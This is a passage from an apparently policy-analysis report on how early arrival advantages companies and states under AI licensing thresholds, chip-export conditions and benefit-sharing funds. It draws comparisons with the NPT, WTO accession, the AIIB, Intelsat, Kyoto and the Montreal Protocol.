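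Rules that apply only above a revenue threshold favour newcomers over established companies. If two companies train identical models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and one had revenue of $2 billion last year and the other $50 million, California requires only the larger one to publish a safety framework. The newcomer loses this advantage once its revenue passes the threshold.

Compute thresholds protect newcomers less as chips improve. At the chip speed used earlier, a cluster of 10,000 chips needs 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but with chips ten times faster it would need 12 days. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the EU law, President Biden's 2023 executive order and a vetoed California bill all let officials revise their thresholds. If officials are slow to raise them, rules meant for a few very large companies will also apply to much smaller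 ones.

Being first can also mean a longer wait for approval. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared approval times for high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited 34% (7.2 months) longer than later companies with similar devices. The novelty of the technology explained little of the gap. Waiting times fell when the regulator published clear guidelines for the device, which suggests that the first applicant waits while the regulator learns how to assess it, and later applicants benefit from that learning. In studies of medicines, however, earlier entrants got faster approval.

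The first developer to seek a licence for a very capable AI model would probably be in the same position as the device companies, because tests for dangerous abilities are still immature. But the first approval can become the standard that later applicants must meet. If officials copied the first developer's testing methods into their guidelines, its rivals would have to change their own methods.

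### Signing the EU code early

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, after consulting companies and others. About 26 companies had signed by 1 August, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), while Meta refused. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security.

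Signatories can use the code to show that they comply. The Commission focuses on whether they follow it, and may count this in their favour when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information and access to their models.

Most of these benefits reward signing at any time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* asked existing developers to sign before 1 August 2025 but set no deadline. A company that signs in 2027 should get the same treatment as one that signed in 2025, with two exceptions:

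- The Commission promised to assume good faith if signatories needed time to carry out their commitments, because the code was so new. A company that signs two years later has a weaker claim to that patience.
- Signatories have a taskforce, which the Commission's AI Office chairs, to agree on how to apply the code. Early members have had more time to shape that interpretation, though later signatories can join.

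The code can't give anyone a lasting exemption, because the AI Office must encourage reviews of it and under the Act it is a stopgap until formal technical standards exist. Companies that follow those standards will get a legal presumption of compliance, which the code doesn't provide. A company with staff on the standards committees may therefore gain more than one that signed the code early. Signing also did little to make OpenAI punctual, since it was a signatory when it published its summaries months after releasing its models.

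### Whether incumbents want licences to shut out rivals

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, especially rules that keep out new competitors. Critics applied this argument to AI in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should license models above a certain level of ability. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of promoting fear of AI to get rules that would hurt open models.

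Altman answered at the hearing that licensing should not burden small companies or open-source projects below the threshold. Supporters of licensing add that only a handful of companies can train the most capable models anyway. Belfield expects frontier training to cost too much for start-ups, academics and open-source groups, whatever the law requires. A licence that applies only to training runs costing billions of dollars would exclude few developers who could otherwise afford them.

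Lobbying since 2023 suggests that large developers don't want strict licensing. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, although it would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Companies that wanted to keep out rivals might have welcomed the bill, but they could also have feared its liability provisions, which would have applied mainly to them.

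The charge is more convincing when it concerns the content of the rules. Large developers may prefer rules that resemble what they already do. Scholefield and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI already tested their models for some dangerous abilities and mentioned these tests in their risk policies. California then required companies of their size to publish safety frameworks. The law mostly requires these companies to do what they already did, while a growing rival has to set up the same procedures for the first time. But the rival can copy published frameworks, which the first companies had to invent.

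A licensing regime can improve safety and still favour incumbents, so its supporters' motives don't determine whether it is worth having. The regime rewards early arrival if a newcomer with an equally safe model can't get a licence at a similar cost. Fees that rise with revenue, published tests and time limits on exemptions would reduce that advantage.

### Licences as a condition for buying chips

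Belfield proposes extending licensing from companies to countries. Governments would first regulate their own frontier developers, for example by requiring risk assessments before large training runs. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check whether each country met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, which draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant.

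The agreement would need few founding members, because almost all production of advanced chips depends on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Those countries would gain the most influence. So would the countries that set up AI safety institutes early, since Belfield wants the agency to grow out of their network, which included Britain, Singapore and Canada. Countries that joined later would have to meet standards they had not helped write.

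Buyers without strong regulators would lose out. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent the condition, and acknowledges that critics could call the system as unfair as the nuclear one. By contrast, if China accepted inspection, it could regain access to chips that current export controls deny it.

Fixed costs would matter for countries as they do for companies. Suppose a certified regulator costs $20 million a year. That adds $200 to the cost of each chip for a country that imports 100,000 chips a year, and $20,000 for one that imports 1,000. Small countries would have good reason to share a regulator or rent computing power abroad.

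A country could gain access at any time by meeting the standards, so early members would have a direct advantage only until latecomers complied. Belfield expects each generation of chips to become outdated within a few years or even months, so buying them in advance would not help an outsider for long. This also limits how much a late member loses by missing one generation, unless AI advances so fast that a short delay is enough to lose the race.

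The United States would be difficult to certify because it has no federal licensing law. Its companies design the chips and have most of their advanced ones made in Taiwan, so members would have to cut the country off if they applied the condition strictly. Exempting it as a founder would mean asking every other buyer to meet a standard that the largest buyer did not.

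## Benefit-sharing funds: who holds a claim and from when

The designers of a benefit-sharing fund for AI must decide who pays in, what triggers a payment, who is entitled to one, how large each share is and how a party acquires a claim, and any of these rules can depend on a date.

A party can buy its claim, receive it for nothing or earn it by restraint, for example by agreeing not to train large models. Selling claims favours whoever has money early. Paying for restraint favours early builders, because a state without chips has nothing to give up. It could also encourage states to build so that they can be paid to stop, much as Kyoto credits led some producers to make extra HFC-23.

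Free claims can also depend on dates. In 1980 Alaska decided to pay residents a dividend from its oil fund, worth $50 for every year they had lived there since statehood in 1959. A resident of one year would have received $50, and someone who had been there since 1959 would have received $1,050. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1982, and Alaska paid everyone the same amount instead.

### Four proposals for AI

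| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who has a claim | What early arrival changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Companies that signed a pledge | Profits above a threshold | Whoever the pledge names | Signing costs little before anyone knows the winner |
| Open Global Investment | The AI company | Dividends, or a rise in the share price | Anyone who buys shares | Early buyers pay less if the company succeeds, and founders may get extra votes |
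| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Undecided | Returns on the fund's investments | Every citizen | Nothing, for citizens |
| Dividend from sold permits | Companies that build after a cap starts | Each sale of permits | Every citizen | Owners of older machines pay nothing |

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise a share of any extremely large profits before they knew which of them would earn such profits. Suppose a company promises 20% of annual profits above $500 billion and sees a 1% chance of one day making $1.5 trillion in a year. It would then owe $200 billion, but today the pledge has an expected cost of only $2 billion. It is better to ask early because a company that had already won would have to give up the full $200 billion. However, early joiners are at a disadvantage because an identical company that never signs keeps all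 its profits.

Valenti writes in *The Intelligence Dividend*, an amateur proposal, that the idea has "mostly sat on the shelf". The proposal would start collecting money at once by charging large AI data centres a few dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity. At $3, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would pay about $2.6 million. Old and new data centres would pay the same rate, and few other schemes in this field do this.

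*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which companies develop AGI and investors around the world, including the governments of rival states, buy their shares. Bostrom thinks the present system is already roughly like this. He suggests a high limit on any one country's holding, such as 20%.

Founder shares reward early arrival, whereas the gain from buying shares cheaply before a company succeeds is mostly a market reward for taking a risk. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share carries one vote and a founder share carries 1,000. If founder shares made up 10% of the company and ordinary shares the rest, the founders would have 99% of the votes. A state that later bought its full 20% would get a fifth of the profits but 0.2% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally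 be widely spread.

Under one version of the model, governments could choose one company as the official developer, restrict its rivals' access to chips and waive competition law. This would also benefit the company's existing shareholders. If the news raised the company's value from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, an investor with 5% would gain $25 billion, and anyone who bought later would pay the higher price.

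### Public funds in the United States

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund among ideas it calls "early and exploratory". The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the plan doesn't specify where the money would come from. Sam Altman had suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size hand over 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. After ten years the fund would own about 22% of a company that had been above the threshold throughout and 2.5% of one in its first year there, so companies that succeeded early would give up the largest share.

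In July 2026 Altman was reportedly considering a simpler scheme in which the leading AI companies would each give 5% of their shares to the American public (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At OpenAI's valuation of $850 billion, 5% would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American. Senator Bernie Sanders wants half, or about $1,250 per American. President Trump is also interested in public stakes, but in June there was no legal mechanism for them (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

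A government can own a stake without citizens having a claim on it. The income from the government's existing shareholdings has no assigned use (Fortune, 2026). A one-off gift of shares would also miss companies founded later. Only today's leaders would give up shares, but the government might be tempted to protect them because it would lose money whenever a newcomer took their customers.

In *AI 2040*, the revenue from the permit auctions goes to citizens. They would need it, since only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Each country's dividend would depend on its cap. If each country paid out its own revenue, in proportion to the compute the scenario gives it in 2040, the average American would receive about seven times as much as the average Chinese citizen.

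### Who ends up owning the capital

Growiec and colleagues compare such policies in a model where production needs physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can do. Once AI can do all the thinking, software becomes abundant and physical capital limits production. Almost all income then goes to the owners of physical capital, and a tax on AI services raises less and less revenue.

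| Policy | Who owns the capital | Who gets the income |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | A small group | The same small group |
| Universal basic capital, an equal right to a share of capital income that nobody can sell | More people | More people |
| Tax on capital, paid out equally | A small group | More people |
| Sold permits, paid out equally | A small group | More people |

Taxes and permits can still do a lot. In the long run, when capital earns all the income, a 30% tax on that income, paid out equally, would roughly halve the variance of incomes, because 0.7² is 0.49. Permits are harder to evade, since companies pay before they build. But early builders would still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues predict that under a capital tax, the owners would lobby to make the payments grow more slowly than their profits. Universal basic capital would have to bar people from selling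 their holdings, or ownership would become concentrated again.

A fund helps only the people it covers. If foreigners own most of a country's chips and AI services, the income goes abroad. In the model, this can reduce inequality at home, but only by making the country poorer. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system and for planning it now.

Bostrom defends open shareholding by comparing it with an American government project owned equally by all Americans and no one else. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares and 0.96 for the American project, so open shareholding is only slightly less unequal on this measure. Equal claims for everyone on Earth would score 0, but Bostrom argues that a project run by the UN has little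 chance of happening, and that governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own.

### The same $100 billion under four rules

Suppose AI earns $100 billion for a group of 200 countries with 8 billion people. A rich country of 80 million people bought 10% of the AI company early for $50 billion, when the company was worth $500 billion. A poorer country of 800 million people invested the same amount later, when the company was worth $5 trillion, and got 1%. A small state of 1 million people invested $50 million at the later price. In total, the countries have invested $1 trillion.

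| Rule | Rich early investor | Populous late joiner | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal country shares | $500 million ($6.25 per person) | $500 million ($0.63) | $500 million ($500) |
| Population | $1 billion ($12.50) | $10 billion ($12.50) | $12.5 million ($12.50) |
| Contribution | $5 billion ($62.50) | $5 billion ($6.25) | $5 million ($5) |
| Shareholding | $10 billion ($125) | $1 billion ($1.25) | $1 million ($1) |

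Only the payout from shareholding depends on when a country paid. The two larger countries invested the same amount, but the one that invested early gets ten times as much. That could still be fair if only one such company in ten succeeds and the others become worthless, because $500 billion would have been a reasonable price and the extra income compensates for the risk. But only a country with $50 billion to spare could have made that early investment.

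The rich country would probably reject a division by population, because it would get $1 billion after investing $50 billion. If half the money were shared according to contributions and half according to population, the rich country would get $3 billion, the populous country $7.5 billion and the small state $8.75 million.

### The high-seas agreement

Few countries have the ships and laboratories to collect organisms from the deep ocean and turn their genes into products such as medicines. The high-seas biodiversity agreement, which governments adopted in June 2023, requires its parties to share the benefits. It entered into force on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, and had 88 by April.

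Since that first day, developed countries in the agreement have owed a special fund a yearly payment equal to half of their normal contribution to the agreement's budget. The fund can't receive the money until it has rules and a bank account (UNSW, *BBNJ treaty enters into force*, 2026). The last preparatory meeting agreed on a process for setting up the fund but left its financial rules unfinished (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23 March*, 2026). Those rules now go to the first conference of the parties in January 2027, and UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026) says negotiators must urgently prepare for it.

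A state that has ratified in time can vote at that conference, while a state that joins in 2030 will have to accept the existing rules. Early membership also costs developed countries money. If a country's normal contribution were $400,000 a year, joining four years late would save it $800,000 in payments to the fund.

The agreement's benefit-sharing rules cover the later use of samples and genetic data from before it took effect, but a state can opt out of this in writing when it joins. The opt-out favours early collectors. Two countries with identical laboratories could have different duties if one collected its samples before joining and opted out, and the other started collecting afterwards. The designers of an AI fund would similarly have to decide whether it covers profits from models that companies trained before it existed.

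### The pandemic agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but states cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them (WHO, 2025). Governments missed the original May 2026 deadline for the annex, extended it by a year, and were still negotiating in November (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Once it opens for signature, the agreement will need 60 ratifications.

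In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. If they made 100 million doses in a month, WHO would get 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. It would distribute them by health risk and need, so a country's share wouldn't depend on when it joined or how much it had paid. Rich countries could still order the other 80 million in advance, but latecomers wouldn't have to wait for those orders to be filled before getting any doses.

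States would gain little from joining the WHO Pandemic Agreement early except influence. Each party would have one vote, and the first conference would have to adopt its rules by consensus, so every state present would have a veto. The annex could still add advantages for members. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival models from the African Group and the EU, which differ on how to treat existing genetic data and on when a user of the system starts to owe something. These differences could affect what a manufacturer owes if it downloaded a sequence before the system began.

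### Would a promised share slow the race?

Bostrom argues that rivals who own shares in the leading AI company have a little less reason to race against it, because they gain if it wins. In RAND's two-country model, described earlier, being first was worth 100 and being second 40. Accelerating against a cautious rival gained a country a fifth of the difference, or 12, while the extra risk took away 10, so both countries accelerated. In this model, a promise to share benefits would have to reduce the difference from 60 to below 50 before accelerating against a cautious rival left a country worse off.

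If the winner promised to give the loser 5, first place would be worth 95 and second place 45. Accelerating would then be worth 10, so a payment of 5 would be just enough to cancel the gain. Any larger payment would make caution the better choice, as long as the other country was cautious too. A payment to third parties, such as the poorest countries, would have to be twice as large, because it would lower the value of winning without raising the value of losing.

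The result depends heavily on how bad losing is and how likely the two countries think the winner is to keep its promise. If second place were worth nothing, the winner would have to promise 25. If the countries also thought there was only a one-in-four chance that the winner would pay, it would have to promise all 100.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a Windfall Clause to a model of competing developers. In the model, companies benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, more often when the competition is more dangerous, and they rarely want to leave after learning how capable their rivals are. This is the most direct test of the idea, but it is mathematical, and the companies in it care only about what the model includes. I know of no experiment that tests whether people race less when promised a share.

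Bostrom writes that shareholding is "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals abandon their own projects. Washington could still ban exports of an American company's best models to a government that held shares in it, and dividends would not restore the military balance. He thinks shares might tip the decision if everyone became convinced that racing was extremely dangerous. A fund that paid only Americans would give China no reason to slow down.

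Wide ownership could also speed up AI development. Companies with more investors can raise money more cheaply, and shareholders in the leading company may oppose a pause that would lower the value of their shares.

### Making the promise credible

The simplest way to make a promise believable is to carry it out early. Recipients need to trust a company less if it transfers 5% of its shares today than if it promises cash after it has won. Even after a share transfer, the host government could seize the company or tax away its profits.

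Bostrom suggests ways to make that harder, including treaties, data centres in several countries and a technical lock. Under such a lock, nine countries, for example, could each hold a key that sends regular messages to the company's data centres, which would run only while at least four messages arrived. Any six countries could then stop the machines if the host broke its word, but no country could do so alone. The host might still find a way round the lock, and it would have good reason to try in a crisis.

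Inside a country, promises to people without economic power can last a long time. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* points out that rich countries make large payments to people who are old, disabled or destitute, and that taxpayers support a legal system that punishes anyone who refuses to contribute. No comparable system would force a winning state to pay a losing one. Members rewrote the seabed regime's payment terms in 1994, before anyone had mined anything, because the countries with the money and the mining companies wanted different terms.

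Protecting one group's claims can also weaken another's. To reassure foreign investors, Bostrom proposes that the American government promise not to impose special punitive taxes on the AGI company. That promise would make early shareholders' claims safer, but it would remove one of the main ways to pay people who never had the chance to buy shares.

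## Founders, latecomers and hold-outs in earlier treaties

How long an early party keeps its advantage depends on how a treaty records that advantage and who can reopen the terms. Four agreements recorded early status in different ways.

| Agreement | A state was early if it | What it got | How long the advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Had tested a nuclear device before 1967 | Membership without giving up its weapons | No end date |
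| World Trade Organization | Belonged to the older trade agreement, the GATT, at the end of 1994 | Membership without an entry price | No end date |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | Applied by 31 March 2015 | Extra votes and first call on the shares | No end date |
| Intelsat | Was on a list of 19 states in August 1964 | A share that newcomers could cut by at most 17% | Ended in 1973 |

### A cut-off for nuclear weapons

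The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, has two classes of member. Nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, and all other members promise never to acquire any. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, only countries that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states.

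The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Suppose one country first tested a bomb in December 1966, an otherwise identical country did so in February 1967, and both applied to join in 1992. The first could keep its weapons, while the second would have to give them up. Amendments need the consent of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so the first country would also gain a veto over them, including any attempt to move the cutoff date.

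France first tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, but neither joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until 1992. They still received the same status as the United States, Britain and Russia, which had belonged from the start. Waiting also spared them more than twenty years of formal duties, such as Article I's ban on helping other states get the bomb (UNODA, *Text of the Treaty*). The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* dates India's first test to May 1974. That was after the treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967, so India can join only as a state without nuclear weapons. The same is true of Israel and Pakistan. South Africa built several bombs but never tested one, and it dismantled them before joining in 1991.

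The cut-off could not start a race to test, because the date had already passed when negotiators proposed it. *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999), a history by a former Soviet arms negotiator, traces the cut-off to a joint American and Soviet draft of 24 August 1967. Without it, a state could have tested a bomb years later and joined the privileged class.

Israel came closest to qualifying. Cohen argues in *Crossing the Threshold* that it could have carried out a full test in the second half of 1966 and later joined the treaty as the sixth nuclear-weapon state. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol ruled out a test because it would have broken a pledge to the United States, defied the treaty talks and perhaps provoked a war with Egypt. Eshkol could not have known that a deadline was about to pass. Cohen also suggests that Israel would have signed the treaty and given up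 the bomb if the treaty had opened in 1967 and war had not broken out that June.

India's case is less clear. An Indian ambassador told French officials in 1974 that India had been ready for an underground explosion since 1967. Even a test that year would have missed the treaty's cutoff. The Indian analyst Kumar asks why India did not test sooner and whether its leaders misjudged what the treaty would mean for them, but concludes that nobody has fully explained its decision to stay out.

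The cut-off did make joining less attractive to India. IDSA's *NPT@50*, which draws on government papers from April 1968, counts the missed date among the ways the treaty harmed Indian interests, since India would have had to renounce a weapon that China could keep. That list is the analyst's own, and the officials who wrote the papers put more weight on China's behaviour, inspections and the right to peaceful nuclear technology. They also advised against proposing amendments, in case other governments concluded that India would sign if it got them. India was therefore not holding out for better terms. According to the Wilson Center's *Waiting for the Bomb*, it had not decided on a full weapons programme either, so the refusal mainly kept its options open.

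Most other states accepted the unequal terms. American intelligence had thought that up to 15 countries had reasons to acquire nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, but only five more have done so since the treaty. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme must partly explain why so few did.

### The price of joining the trade system late

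The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the GATT on 1 January 1995. The GATT's 128 members could become original members of the WTO by accepting the new rules and submitting their own lists of tariff limits. A later applicant joins "on terms to be agreed", and any member can take part in the negotiations, ask for lower tariffs and demand changes to the applicant's laws. The applicant has little to ask for in return, because the members have already settled their own limits.

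Governments saw the change coming, and fourteen countries joined the GATT during 1994, four of them in December. Former colonies could join without an entry negotiation by taking over the rights and duties that their colonial rulers had accepted for them. The Solomon Islands joined on 28 December 1994. Its neighbour Vanuatu applied the next year and got in only in 2012. According to WTO tariff data, the average tariff ceiling, the highest rate a country may charge, is about 79% for the Solomon Islands and 40% for Vanuatu. But early entrants could choose their own ceilings, and some chose low ones. Papua New Guinea also joined in December 1994, and its average ceiling is only about 32%.

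The gap is wider among large economies. The last column counts the special promises that each country made to get into the WTO.

| Country | Joined the GATT or WTO | Average tariff ceiling | Special promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1948 | 51% | None |
| Brazil | 1948 | 31% | None |
| China | 2001 | 10% | 82 |
| Vietnam | 2007 | 12% | 70 |
| Russia | 2012 | 8% | About 160 |

India usually charges tariffs far below its ceiling, so it can raise one from 15% to 40% without breaking a rule. China has almost no room to raise its tariffs within the rules.

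Some of China's promises went beyond anything original members had accepted. For twelve years, other members could restrict a surge of Chinese imports on weaker evidence of harm than they needed for imports from anyone else. The United States used this rule in 2009 to put a 35% tariff on Chinese tyres. China also gave up taxes on most exports. When it taxed exports of rare earths and other raw materials, WTO judges ruled against it and did not let it rely on the usual environmental exceptions. Argentina, an original member, has taxed soybean exports for years without breaking WTO rules.

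China had tried to avoid this position. The Republic of China was one of the GATT's 23 founders, but the government in Taiwan withdrew in 1950. In 1986 Beijing applied to resume the old seat instead of joining as a newcomer, and it pushed to finish before the WTO opened. It missed that deadline and negotiated for another seven years.

These terms reflect more than the date China joined. By 2001 it was a very large exporter with many state-owned companies, and members would have wanted safeguards whenever it applied. It's also uncertain how much the promises hurt the countries that made them. *The Value of Making Commitments Externally* (Tang and Wei, 2009) found that joining the GATT or WTO raised growth and investment only for countries that went through a demanding entry process. *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* (Allee and Scalera, 2012) found a similar pattern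 for trade. Countries that entered by the easy colonial route gained little, perhaps because they had changed little. Latecomers clearly give up more freedom to set policy, but some of the policies they give up may have been bad.

### Extra votes at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013 to lend for roads, power stations and similar projects. Governments that applied by 31 March 2015 could help write its charter and become founding members.

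Each founder received 600 extra votes. All members also split a pool of basic votes equally, 12% of the total, and get one vote for each share they hold. If all 57 prospective founders had joined, the bank would have had about 1.15 million votes, and each founder's bonus would have been about 0.05% of the total. The bonus would have raised the votes of a tiny state with 100 shares by 24%, but Germany's by only about 1%. To get 600 votes through shares, a member would have to subscribe $60 million, paying $12 million in cash and the rest only if the bank needed it.

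The allocation of shares mattered more to large countries. The founders divided about 98% of the original capital, mostly according to the size of their economies. Italy, a founder, has 25,718 shares. Canada, whose economy was about five-sixths as large, applied in 2016 and got 9,954. Canada might have wanted fewer shares than Italy anyway, but nothing close to Italy's allocation was left.

Britain announced its application to join the bank on 12 March 2015, although the United States had urged its allies to stay out. France, Germany and Italy followed within a week, Switzerland on 20 March, and Denmark and the Netherlands on 28 March. Sweden and Norway applied in the last few days. Seventeen European states from outside the bank's Asian region became prospective founders, and almost all of them decided within three weeks.

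The deadline explains much of the timing, but probably less of the decision to join. A deadline alone would have produced a rush in the last few days, but the rush began soon after Britain's announcement, which suggests that each government found it easier to ignore Washington once another had done so. Belgium, Ireland and Canada joined later without founders' terms, so access to the bank was evidently enough for some states. The United States and Japan, the two richest states that opposed the project, never applied despite the founders' terms.

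The bank was also somewhat flexible about when founders had to ratify. The deadline was the end of 2016, but the bank extended it for a few of them, including Brazil, which completed its membership in 2020.

### Intelsat's temporary majority

Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States had the technology, and the other founders wanted access to it and some say in running the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a bargain in which the United States got control for a few years in exchange for a promise to renegotiate.

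Article XII of the *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964), available in the Supreme Court E-Library, protected the founders. Each member's votes matched its quota, the percentage of the system's cost that it paid. New members reduced everyone's quota proportionally, but the original quotas of all states outside the founding list could not total more than 17%, so each founder would keep at least 83% of its first quota.

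Forethought gives the American share as 60.1% and says it could never fall below 50.5%. The two figures are inconsistent, because 83% of 60.1 is 49.9. The list of quotas that Britain's foreign ministry published, FCDO (1966), gives the American quota as 61.0%, and the 19 quotas add up to 100% only with that figure. The floor was therefore 50.6%, and 60.1 looks like 61.0 with two digits swapped.

The correction matters because Intelsat's committee took ordinary decisions by a simple majority of votes cast. With 50.6% of the votes, the United States could win any such decision alone, as long as members with another 8.5% attended. With 49.9%, it might have needed an ally.

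Fourteen kinds of decision, such as budgets and the choice of satellite, had a stricter rule: supporters needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's votes. With the American share at 61%, a proposal needed 73.5%, so the United States had to find partners, but the other members could not pass such a proposal without it. The United States would have kept this veto until its share fell to 43.75%, when the other members' 56.25% would have been just enough to outvote it. The 17% cap protected the veto and also guaranteed the United States a majority on routine business.

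Most of the American share was a reward for size and money. Negotiators based quotas on expected telephone traffic, and the United States agreed to pay 61% of an estimated $200 million, or $122 million. Founders were rewarded for being early by a 17% cap on the combined quota of all later members. If later members' traffic had justified a combined 34%, each would have got half the quota it would have received as a founder. Founders also had more secure seats. A member needed 1.5% for its own committee seat and kept it even if newcomers diluted its quota to 1.25%, while a newcomer that entered with 1.25% had to share a seat.

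The agreement was also meant to be temporary. Article IX required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference soon after, with the aim of replacing the interim terms by 1970. The talks took longer, and the interim terms stayed in force until February 1973. The permanent terms capped the American vote at 40%, whatever the US share of use, and ended the American company Comsat's management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979.

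European governments had considered a rival system but lacked the technology, and both sides expected Europe's bargaining position to improve as it caught up. The United States cared most about the early choices, and by 1973 it had the system it wanted, with geostationary satellites and cheaper ground stations for poorer countries. The US advantage lasted eight and a half years but shaped the network for much longer, which is part of why Forethought sees Intelsat as a model for an international AI project.

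The promise of renegotiation also gave other states less reason to stay out. A country that joined in 1964 could use the satellites while it waited for better terms, and it could take part in the 1969 talks as a member.

### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

States sometimes gain more by waiting than by signing early. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by at least 55 states, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. When the United States, with 36.1% of those emissions, pulled out in March 2001, the remaining countries accounted for 63.9%. Without Russia's 17.4%, they had only 46.5%, so the protocol could no longer take effect unless Russia ratified.

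Russia's terms improved within months. Each country could use carbon absorbed by its managed forests to help meet its target, up to a national limit. In July 2001 negotiators set Russia's limit at 17.6 million tonnes of carbon a year, and in November, at Marrakesh, they raised it to 33 million. The increase equalled about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 280 million over the five years of the protocol's first period.

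Russia already had a surplus of more than 5 billion tonnes because of the 1990 base year, which it was struggling to sell. The extra forest credits added only about 5% to that surplus. They mostly gave Russian negotiators a success to show at home.

The more useful concession came from outside the climate talks. In May 2004, before Russia had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the EU agreed to terms for supporting Russia's entry into the WTO. The EU had wanted Russia to stop selling gas cheaply to its own industry, but it settled for gradual price rises. President Putin said the same day that the EU's flexibility would help the case for Kyoto. Russia ratified in November 2004 and the protocol took effect in February 2005, but Russia did not join the WTO until 2012. The two sides did not publish a formal exchange, and the EU had its own reasons to want Russia in the WTO, so the size of the concession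 is uncertain.

### China, India and the ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol began in 1987 with limits on CFCs, which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries that used few CFCs got a ten-year delay, during which they could increase their use up to 0.3 kilograms per person a year. China and India stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the switch to substitutes.

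China and India had a strong bargaining position over the Montreal Protocol because their use of CFCs could grow so much. They had almost 2 billion people between them, so at the protocol's limit for developing countries of 0.3 kilograms per person, they could have used nearly 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986. If they had stayed outside the protocol, even that limit would not have applied.

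In June 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting gases. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined, which was understood to mean mainly China and India. Developing countries got half the seats on the committee that runs the fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved about $4 billion of projects.

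Besides the fund, trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join. From 1990, members stopped importing CFCs from outsiders, and they planned to extend the ban to products that contained them, which would hurt any non-member that hoped to export refrigerators. Because the restrictions and the fund came at the same time, the timing of the two accessions can't show which mattered more. The larger budget does show that members thought the money would help.

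This reward for waiting was open to every country, including those that had not waited. Mexico ratified in March 1988, before any other country and with no promise of a fund, yet it could draw on the fund as freely as India. Joining early left Mexico no better or worse off, except that it took on a few duties sooner. By contrast, only Russia received its forest credits and trade terms, so a similar country that had ratified promptly would have missed out on them.

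### What the successful hold-outs had in common

The table compares these hold-outs with three latecomers that got nothing for waiting.

| Latecomer | Could the members do without it? | What did it lose by staying out? | Could members still change the terms? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, Kyoto | No, after the United States left | Little | Yes | Better terms |
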